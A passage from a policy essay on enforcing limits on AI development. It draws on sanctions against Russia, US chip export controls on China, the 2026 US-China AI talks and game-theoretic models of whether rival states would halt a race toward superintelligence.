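The coalition first hoped to deter the invasion. In December 2021 President Biden warned Putin of severe economic consequences, but also said he was not considering sending American troops to Ukraine. Putin invaded anyway. He may have expected a quick victory and sanctions as mild as those that followed his seizure of Crimea in 2014. Nobody knows whether he would have held back if he had foreseen how severe the sanctions would be.

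The second aim, ending the war, required compellence, which has failed so far. In September 2022 Russia declared four Ukrainian regions its own territory, which made withdrawal more humiliating. Ukraine has since reduced its immediate demand, and President Zelensky has offered to stop the fighting along the current front line (Meduza, *Zelensky says Ukraine is ready for a ceasefire along the front line*, 2026). The New Voice of Ukraine's *Putin plans to continue war against Ukraine until at least spring 2027* (2026) cites American and European intelligence that Putin is not ready for serious talks. Negotiations in Abu Dhabi in November produced no breakthrough, and Fenbert's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026) reports that the parties have set no date for the next round.

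Sanctions have achieved more of the third aim, reducing Russia's means to fight. Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026) reports that the EU added about 1,600 names in October 2026, which its foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said would make weapons "harder, slower and more expensive" to produce. Her claim is believable, and slowing weapons production may have saved Ukrainian lives. But BOFIT judges that Russia can still pay for the war and produce what it needs. Under an AI limit, slowing a prohibited project would be valuable only if the delay were long enough for something else to stop it.

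Some economists think sanctions would have worked if the coalition had also blockaded Russia's oil exports. Brooks (2026), in *Russia After Five Years of War*, recalls expecting in 2022 that sanctions would wreck the Russian economy and force a withdrawal. He blames their failure on the lack of a blockade like the one the United States now has on Iran's oil exports. A blockade would certainly have hurt Russia more than a price cap. But it would have meant using force to stop the trade of a nuclear-armed state, which Iran is not. The coalition would also have had to accept much higher oil prices, which it was unwilling to do even in 2026.

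### What NATO states ruled out

In March 2022 Ukraine asked NATO to close Ukrainian airspace to Russian aircraft. NATO refused because its pilots would have had to shoot down Russian planes, which could have started a war across Europe. Biden said direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be the Third World War. Russia in turn did not bomb the depots in Poland through which the first Western weapons reached Ukraine.

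NATO countries armed Ukraine instead, and limited both the weapons and their use. The United States relaxed its limits in steps.

| Date | What Washington allowed |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | Rocket launchers, after Ukraine promised not to fire them into Russia |
| January 2023 | American tanks |
| May 2023 | Training on F-16 fighters, which allies would supply |
| October 2023 | ATACMS ballistic missiles with a shorter range, for use inside Ukraine |
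| May 2024 | Strikes with some American weapons on Russian territory near Kharkiv |
| November 2024 | ATACMS strikes inside Russia |

Russia answered the last step by publishing a revised nuclear doctrine, which treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. Two days later it fired a conventionally armed Oreshnik, a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

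Critics of this caution argue that each step passed without nuclear retaliation, so Western governments could have taken all of them in 2022, when Russia was less prepared. Defenders reply that Russia may have tolerated the steps because they were small and slow. The lack of nuclear retaliation fits both views. Western governments used the small steps of Schelling's wading child to enforce limits rather than to evade them, and took more than two years to do it.

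### The autumn of 2022

On the first day of the invasion, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. Fears of nuclear use were most serious in the autumn, when a Ukrainian offensive routed Russian troops near Kharkiv. Putin called up reservists and promised to use every available means to defend Russian territory, adding that he was not bluffing. He then announced the annexation of four regions that Russia did not fully control, so by his definition Ukrainian troops fighting there were attacking Russia.

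Biden said in October that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis. The journalists David Sanger and Bob Woodward later reported that the American estimate of the chance of Russian nuclear use was as high as 50 per cent. In Sanger's account, that figure applied only if Russian lines collapsed and Ukraine seemed about to retake Crimea. American officials privately warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use of nuclear weapons.

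In November 2022 Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson, which it had annexed six weeks earlier, and did not use a nuclear weapon. Its nuclear threats had therefore failed to protect territory it called its own. But the Russian troops left in good order and Ukraine did not threaten to take Crimea, so the American estimate was never tested. The main effect of the threats may have been on NATO, which stayed out of the fighting.

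### Ukraine's attacks inside Russia

On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region, becoming the first foreign army to seize Russian territory since the Second World War. They took more than 1,000 square kilometres. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, and retook most of the area by spring 2025 with the help of North Korean soldiers.

Ukraine also attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces. In May 2024 its drones damaged a missile-warning radar at Armavir, which worried American officials. On 1 June 2025 drones hidden in lorries attacked several air bases, one of them in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The targets included nuclear-capable strategic bombers that had been launching conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and half of those destroyed. Russian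 doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt Russia's nuclear retaliation, but Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones.

These attacks, like India's strikes on Pakistan, show that attacking a nuclear-armed state does not always lead to nuclear war. They are evidence that e, the chance of escalation in the earlier inequality for data centres, can be far below 1, although attacks within a single war give little indication of how far.

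Ukraine's drone attacks are weaker evidence about how a nuclear power would respond to an attack by another nuclear power. Russia could punish Ukraine with conventional weapons every night, and it didn't have to fear that Ukraine would use nuclear weapons first, because Ukraine had none. Ukraine was also defending itself against an invasion, so Russia would probably have lost much of its support from China and India if it had replied with nuclear weapons. The drones left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles intact. If American missiles were flying towards Russia or China, the government there would have to decide within minutes whether they were aimed at its nuclear forces.

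The closest evidence to the AI case is NATO's refusal to shoot at Russian forces, even in Ukraine, although its members regarded the invasion as an attack on European security. Bombing a data centre inside Russia would have been a larger step. Governments that feared extinction might accept more risk than NATO did, but they would have to be much more frightened than European leaders were in 2022.

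The confrontation also damaged other agreements. Perry World House calls the war a key obstacle to extending New START. States that try to punish a breach of AI limits could likewise lose the violator's cooperation on nuclear weapons when they most need it.

### The time that sanctions take

The coalition froze Russia's reserves within four days of the invasion, but most of its measures took far longer. The EU's ban on seaborne Russian crude took effect on 5 December 2022, 284 days after the invasion. In that time, the twelve-day training run in the earlier Chinese example could have finished more than twenty times, and the much larger 117-day run on a million chips could have finished twice. The EU did not restrict AI services until more than three and a half years after the invasion. The Russian economy shrank in 2022 but rebounded, and its growth did not slow to 1 per cent until 2025.

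Governments could save some of that time by agreeing on sanctions in advance, as Baruch wanted to do for atomic violations. They would still have to wait for the economic damage to change the violator's mind. A state that already had its chips and electricity could finish training in the meantime, and might then hope its new system would help it withstand the sanctions.

Sanctions would be more likely to work against a state that still had to build its data centres. Russia could keep fighting with its own oil, soldiers and factories, but China cannot yet make enough advanced AI chips for itself. Western governments could freeze Russian reserves quickly because the money was already in Western accounts. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a violator's chips in foreign data centres, which the host could switch off on the first day. The United States has chosen to act before any breach by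 restricting sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

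## American limits on chip sales to China

American restrictions on chip sales to China are the only measure now in force that slows a nuclear-armed great power's AI development without violence, but they do not enforce any agreed limit. China has signed no agreement that forbids large training runs, and American companies carry out such runs themselves.

The United States designed the controls to protect its own lead. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the first aim of the 2022 rules was to "strangle" China's AI and supercomputing industries. CSIS doubted that controls only on military buyers could work, because China's armed forces have access to the best Chinese commercial AI. In November 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, justified its newest rule on grounds of American national security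 and did not mention people losing control of AI (BIS 2026).

The controls are not compellence in Schelling's sense, because Washington has not named any change in China's AI projects for which it would lift the controls. They have carried little risk of war so far. In four years China has responded with trade measures and has not threatened force.

### A supply chain with few suppliers

The United States can deny China chips because the supply chain depends on a few American designers, the manufacturer TSMC in Taiwan and the machine-builder ASML in the Netherlands. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor, is nearly as concentrated, coming mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Japanese companies supply other chipmaking machines and many of the chemicals.

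The United States applies its chip limits to foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for some goods made abroad with American technology or tools. TSMC uses American tools, so Washington can stop it from making advanced chips for Chinese customers.

American toolmakers got around earlier controls by shipping to China from plants in other countries. Axios' *Commerce Department hits China with sweeping export controls* (2024) reports that the Commerce Department closed this route in December 2024 by claiming authority over foreign-made tools that contain controlled circuits. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* adds that the department offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted matching controls. Washington thus needed allied governments to cooperate, but it could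 also threaten to regulate their companies directly.

### The rules since 2022

| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred sales of the most powerful AI chips and some chip-making tools |
| October 2023 | Extended the ban to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | Added HBM and 24 types of chip-making equipment |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 limits |
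| July 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 after all |
| December 2025 | Announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200 |
| January 2026 | Began reviewing H200 licences case by case |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in foreign data centres that do large amounts of computing for Chinese companies |

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the first version, the 2022 rule, relied too much on the speed of the links between chips, which manufacturers could easily reduce or understate. Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. The weakness matters for any training threshold, because DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for less than two months to train V3, the model that exceeded MIRI's proposed limit.

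The later reversals look more like trade policy than arms control. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), President Trump announced the H200 sales on 8 December 2025, and a 25 per cent tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States for testing, took effect with the licensing rule on 15 January. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the chips may not go to military users and that exports may not exceed half the computing power shipped to American customers for domestic use. That cap was probably not designed to prevent a dangerous training run, because it rises with domestic sales.

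### Chinese computing in foreign data centres

Chinese companies could avoid the controls by renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and elsewhere without importing them. The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China. The rule covers data centres worldwide and counts linked sites together. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Washington also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it feared buyers there would pass them on to China.

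The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the efficiency assumed earlier for the Chinese training run, that many chips would reach the treaty draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. A site too small for the American rule to cover could therefore still exceed the proposed treaty's limit.

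The rule may also weaken later enforcement. If Chinese companies move their computing back to China, host countries can no longer switch off the chips those companies use after a breach. But Washington could reasonably answer that it cannot count on Malaysia or Brazil to confront China in a crisis.

### How many chips China has

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the most detailed estimates. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25 per cent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

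Smuggling has made up part of the difference. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The evidence comes from American indictments and journalism, and from customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. CNAS, another Washington research institute, judged in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggling had probably undermined the controls significantly.

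If smuggled chips are a third of the total, China has the equivalent of about 2 million H100s. The hypothetical training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needed 100,000 of them, or 5 per cent, for twelve days. The controls would not have prevented that run, but they do limit how far a Chinese breach could go. The run of 10²⁸ FLOP described earlier would occupy all 2 million chips for about two months, and it would take longer in practice because the chips belong to many companies and not all of them could work on a single model.

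The uncertainty is also a problem for a future agreement, because inspectors could not start with a reliable register of China's chips. Epoch's high estimate of smuggled chips exceeds its low one by 1.3 million, thirteen times the number in the hypothetical data centre.

China's own chip production is still small by comparison. The most powerful chip from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and to stay three to four years behind in chip performance until at least 2030. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, and if Huawei cannot get it from abroad, its output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

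### The effect on Chinese models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the chip figures suggest. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* put the American lead at "mere months" in May 2026. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned in its headline that the gap could reach nine months.

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If better methods yield a threefold gain each year, as assumed earlier, a country with a seventh of the computing power would need almost two years of progress to match its rival's largest run. This estimate is rough because neither country puts all its chips into one model. But Chinese developers have found other ways to catch up. Asia Times describes designs that activate only part of a model for each query. It also reports allegations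 that Chinese companies rely on distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers.

American companies have recently made distillation harder, so it is difficult to tell how much of the current Chinese slowdown comes from the chip controls. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.AI had missed its November release date for a new flagship model, partly because of these safeguards. The new rule on foreign data centres could push the release into 2027. Moonshot, another Chinese company, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing abroad. Both forecasts come from unnamed people and were made within days of the rule taking effect.

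If Moonshot's forecast is right, its next major model would arrive at least six months late. That delay would be a considerable success for a policy meant to preserve a lead of a few months. It would be a much smaller success for an international limit on superintelligence, unless governments used the time to agree on something more lasting.

### Rare earths and the trade truce

China controls materials that American industry needs. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in electric motors, computer drives and weapons. In April 2025, after steep new American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and magnets. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that the American Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Washington had to resume Nvidia sales to get the materials moving again, though it quotes no official Chinese demand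 about chips. Nvidia had also lobbied hard to sell the H20, so the shortage may not have been the only reason Washington allowed sales again.

The two governments clashed again that autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced much broader rare-earth controls that would apply worldwide. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, each side agreed to suspend its new measures for a year, until November 2026. The American rule had been in force for about six weeks when it was suspended. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* notes that China also promised general licences for exports of rare earths and several other materials to American users.

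The truce affected other disputes too. CSIS reports that in December 2025 the administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data, because officials feared that sanctions would endanger the trade deal. China gave up less than it seemed to. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports that China's rare-earth exports in May 2026 were still about 50 per cent below their level before the restrictions.

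Despite China's pressure, Nvidia's best chips and ASML's most advanced machines remained off limits, and in November 2026 Washington went further with the rule on foreign data centres. China apparently obtained only weaker chips and the suspension of a new rule. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, argues that both governments have overused supply chains as weapons, since every control invites retaliation and none has produced stable leverage.

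### Chips that Beijing kept out

By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had arrived, this time because Beijing was holding them back. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August, under China's own import licences. In November AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

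An H200 computes about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Letting in the chips in Hong Kong would therefore raise China's AI computing power by roughly 30 per cent. Chinese companies plainly want them, since the price of a server with eight H200s had about tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these licensed chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that she gave no reason.

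Lizzi Lee, also of the Asia Society, describes an argument inside the Chinese government between security officials, who fear dependence on American technology, and others who want the computing power now. The compromise reported in July was to let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training and have them use Chinese chips mainly to run finished models. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS suggests that China is also reluctant because buying the H200 means depending on Taiwan, where TSMC makes it.

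A threat to withhold chips has less effect on a government already willing to do without some of them. But the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have still ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules permit, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

### Whether denial speeds up self-sufficiency

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the controls were losing American companies a huge market and pushing China to build its own industry. Huawei's recent growth partly supports his argument. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* reported that Huawei expected AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, after tighter American controls interrupted sales of the H20. In 2023 it released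 a phone with a processor more advanced than the American controls were supposed to allow China to make.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations takes the opposite view in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, arguing that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI's figures support his first point, showing that Huawei's sales are rising but Nvidia's output is growing faster. Epoch's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that controls on chip-making equipment raise the cost of large-scale production in China, and that the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. Beijing's handling of the H200 also weakens Huang's case, because Beijing kept protecting Chinese chipmakers even when American chips were available.

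McGuire's argument is probably the stronger one for the next few years. But a violator would not have to match Nvidia, because it could replace the 100,000 H100s in the hypothetical data centre with about 200,000 of Huawei's best chips. Huawei's expected revenue for 2026 would be enough to buy more than 200,000 of these chips if they cost less than $60,000 each. They would use more electricity than the H100s and probably break down more often.

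This makes it difficult to enforce an AI limit by denying China chips. If the United States withholds chips for years before any agreement exists, China has time and reason to develop replacements, but if it sells chips freely, China will already have installed them by the time of a breach. The licensed chips described earlier, which stop working unless several states renew their licenses, would avoid both problems, but China would first have to accept them.

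### Who could deny chips to the United States

If the United States broke an agreed AI limit, its suppliers would have to restrict sales to it, as it has restricted chip sales to China. In theory, they have the means to do so.

Taiwan has the strongest leverage, because TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia and most of its American competitors. TSMC has begun production in Arizona, but Taiwan's government restricts the transfer of the newest manufacturing methods abroad. Using this leverage would be extremely dangerous for Taiwan, which relies on American weapons, and perhaps American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion. Feifei Hung, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, warns that even a policy that looked like hedging against Washington could cause friction. Taiwan can use its importance to discourage the great powers from bargaining over its future, but it could hardly force one of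 them to stop training a model.

The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling new machines to chip plants that serve American companies, which would make it hard for the plants to expand. It could also stop ASML from servicing the machines they already have, which would gradually reduce their output. But ASML depends on American parts, including light sources made in California, so Washington could retaliate against the company at once.

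South Korea could probably hurt American AI production faster. Nvidia's chips need high-bandwidth memory as much as Huawei's do, and Micron could not soon replace both SK Hynix and Samsung. Japan could withhold chemicals and specialised equipment. Both countries host American troops and rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, and they would lose some of their best customers if they cut off supplies. The four suppliers would also have to act together, since any one that kept selling might help the United States work around the others' restrictions.

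China can withhold rare earths and other metals, and it has already shown that this can change American policy. Its most extreme option, a blockade of Taiwan, would stop most of the world's production of AI processors, but it could start a war with the United States and would also hurt China badly. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

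Even if all five cut off supplies, the United States would still have the chips already in its data centres. At the end of 2025, Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, enough to complete the run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 23 days if it could use them all together. The suppliers would have had to cut off the United States years earlier, before there was any breach to punish, to leave it without enough chips for such a run.

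## The American and Chinese talks of 2026 and whether consent could hold

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold a dialogue on its risks and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. According to the American side, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. These agreements don't limit AI training or include verification or enforcement. Some advocates of AI limits think enforcement would hardly matter if both governments understood how dangerous a race would be, because neither would then want to start one.

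### Two accounts of three meetings

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. Four days after the visit, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* noted that this confirmed earlier remarks by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The newsletter aisafetychina reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that Bessent had counted the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements. The dialogue would end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S.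 Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, called the outcome "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertised deals and Beijing advertised a doctrine.

The accounts of the September visit match more closely. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announcement, reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes both in nearly the same words but calls the technology "super intelligence". Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said both presidents had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text still refers to AI. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not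 a negotiation about AI that far exceeds humans.

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the AI safety channel, or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

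Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, he instead announced that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the same interview, he spoke only of a "major military operation". The first wording would cover an AI system that picks targets in a skirmish, but the second probably would not.

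The Chinese account does not mention the agreement on military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but makes no commitment. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The two countries had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

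Trump also opposes international rules on AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he rejected global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, although he said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards in July. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on Bessent's plans, reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A cap on only the United States and China would threaten that leadership more directly than most global rules, even though it would not be global regulation.

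Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes the September measures as confidence-building, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. She writes that they are not arms control and would not restrain AI development in either country. She was writing before Shenzhen, but nothing announced there changes this.

The incident channel could still be useful in a crisis over AI limits, although it cannot make either side accept what the other says. A government that had lost control of its model could warn the other side before they mistook the result for an attack. Enforcers could also tell a violator exactly what would end the pressure, an assurance that the Soviet Union never gave China in 1969.

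### Why both might halt without being forced

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the fullest case that consent could be enough. It responds to Americans who want a crash programme to build superintelligence before China does, because they think whoever gets it first will have a decisive military advantage. The paper accepts for the sake of argument that this is true and that governments are rational and well informed. It then argues that these premises make racing ruinous, even for the winner.

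As in the case for MAIM, a rival that feared for its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. Secrecy would not prevent this, because if spies can steal the work, the rival keeps up and racing gains nothing, and if they cannot, the rival has more reason to use force. A system that could overpower every army would also have to improve extremely fast, so its makers would have little time to learn how to control it, and losing control would threaten the state that built it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have decisive power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this could end the liberal democracy in the United States that the race was supposed to protect.

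They conclude that each state would prefer to halt as long as the other did too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

MIRI's online supplement *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* says that people who expect a country to cheat are picturing a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. MIRI's hope that frightened leaders would join a ban willingly rests on a more pessimistic premise, that even the winner of a race would die.

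### Two payoff tables

Simple numbers make the disagreement easier to see. The table shows what a state gets from each choice, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State halts | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival halts. On average, halting pays 4p, and racing pays

3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Halting is at least as good as not halting when p, the probability that the rival halts, is 0.5 or more. Katzke and Futerman use payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0 (their printed table makes sense only if the column player's payoff comes first). With those payoffs, a state should halt if it thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to halt.

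Now suppose racing alone yields 5 instead of 3. Racing then yields 1 + 4p, which is more than the 4p from halting for any p. Both states race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both halted. Promises are useless because a state does better by racing even if it believes its rival will halt.

So a great deal depends on whether leaders think racing alone is better or worse than a mutual halt. Suppose a controlled superintelligence is worth 6 to a state that has it alone, a catastrophe is worth 0, and x is the chance that the state loses control. Racing alone then pays

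6 × (1 − x)

This is 3 if x is 50 per cent, 5 if x is about 17 per cent, and 5.7 if x is 5 per cent, as in MIRI's example. The two tables can therefore describe the same project as seen by two leaders who disagree about the danger. With these numbers, a leader prefers a mutual halt only if x is above a third.

A bigger prize raises that figure. If sole control of superintelligence is worth 40, x must be above 90 per cent. Katzke and Futerman would object that the danger grows with the prize, because only very rapid progress could produce such dominance, and AI is hardest to control when progress is rapid. That is plausible, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is, and their argument works only if leaders think it likely or fear war or a coup enough to make up the difference.

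One of their own examples shows that fear of superintelligence may not be enough to stop a country from building it. In it, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, so they build. They would hold back only if they thought China less than 10 per cent likely to go ahead.

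Both governments also have to see the situation in the first way, and each has to believe that the other does. If China thinks racing alone is worth 5, it will race. An American government that values racing alone at 3 but knows what China thinks will race too, because it gets 1 if both race and 0 if only China does.

Public statements give little sign that either government prefers a mutual halt. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins" and cites a Chinese five-year plan to seize "the commanding heights" of science and technology. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness between the two countries includes not seeking "unilateral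 absolute advantage". That sounds closer to restraint, but it would also suit a country that is behind and wants its rival to slow down. Leaders may be more worried than they admit publicly.

### What verification changes

Katzke and Futerman point out that verification does not change the payoffs but makes a breach visible, so a state that breaks the agreement can expect the other to race as well.

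Let d be the chance that a state that has halted notices a breach and restarts its programme before the violator wins. If it does, both states get 1, the same as if both had raced from the start. The table shows how likely the rival must be to halt for halting to be the better choice.

| Chance of restarting in time (d) | Racing alone pays 3 | Racing alone pays 5 | Racing alone pays 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
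| 0 | 50% | never | never |
| 0.5 | 20% | 33% | never |
| 0.9 | 3% | 4% | never |
| 0.95 | 2% | 2% | 5% |

Verification can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If the payoff from racing alone is 5, d must be above 25 per cent for this to happen, so even fairly poor verification helps. If the payoff is 40, d must be above 92 per cent. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who believes, as many supporters of limits do, that the first superintelligence will dominate the world, unless they also think its makers would very probably lose control of it.

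Everyone notices an open breach, so d depends only on how fast the other state can respond. The hypothetical Chinese training run took twelve days. The United States could start its own run within that time if it had kept its data centres and staff ready. But that readiness would also let it race at short notice, and China would have to trust that it was not about to do so.

States might also refuse inspections for fear of exposing military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal such secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, because its development would need the very largest data centres and could be kept apart from military computing. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training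 over many sites or needed much less computing.

Their argument still relies in part on threats. They doubt that a treaty would need military enforcement, partly because the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". The rational leaders they describe halt in part because they expect to be attacked if they go on, much as they would under MAIM.

### Restraint by the leading state

As an alternative to a halt, Patell and Guest propose that the United States keep developing AI but bind itself not to use it to threaten the survival of other states. This policy, which they call restraint, is meant to give rivals less reason to start a preventive war. They argue that it is in America's own interest and note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

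In the first payoff table, a rival's restraint would raise the payoff for a state that halts while the rival races. Suppose China believed American promises enough to raise that payoff from 0 to 0.8. China would then do better by halting if it thought there was at least a 17 per cent chance that the United States would halt too, rather than the 50 per cent needed before. The same promise would not persuade a Chinese government that expected a payoff of 5 from racing alone.

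The difficulty is making the promise believable. Patell and Guest compare several methods:

- **Public pledges** would damage America's reputation if it broke them, but a state that dominated the world might not care.
- **Spending money to show good faith** proves little, because an aggressive government has even more reason to pay for its rivals' patience.
- **Assets in escrow**, which the United States would lose if it broke its word, give it a material reason to keep it. The assets would have to be worth more than world dominance.
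- **AI systems that refuse to help attack another state's sovereignty** would be the strongest guarantee, but nobody can yet make such refusals reliable, or prove to a rival that no other systems exist.

Patell and Guest think no single measure is enough but hope that several together might be. Their best argument is that the promise does not have to be perfect. A rival that is unsure whether dominance is possible may need only a little reassurance, and the reassurance has to last only until the rival catches up or finds some other protection.

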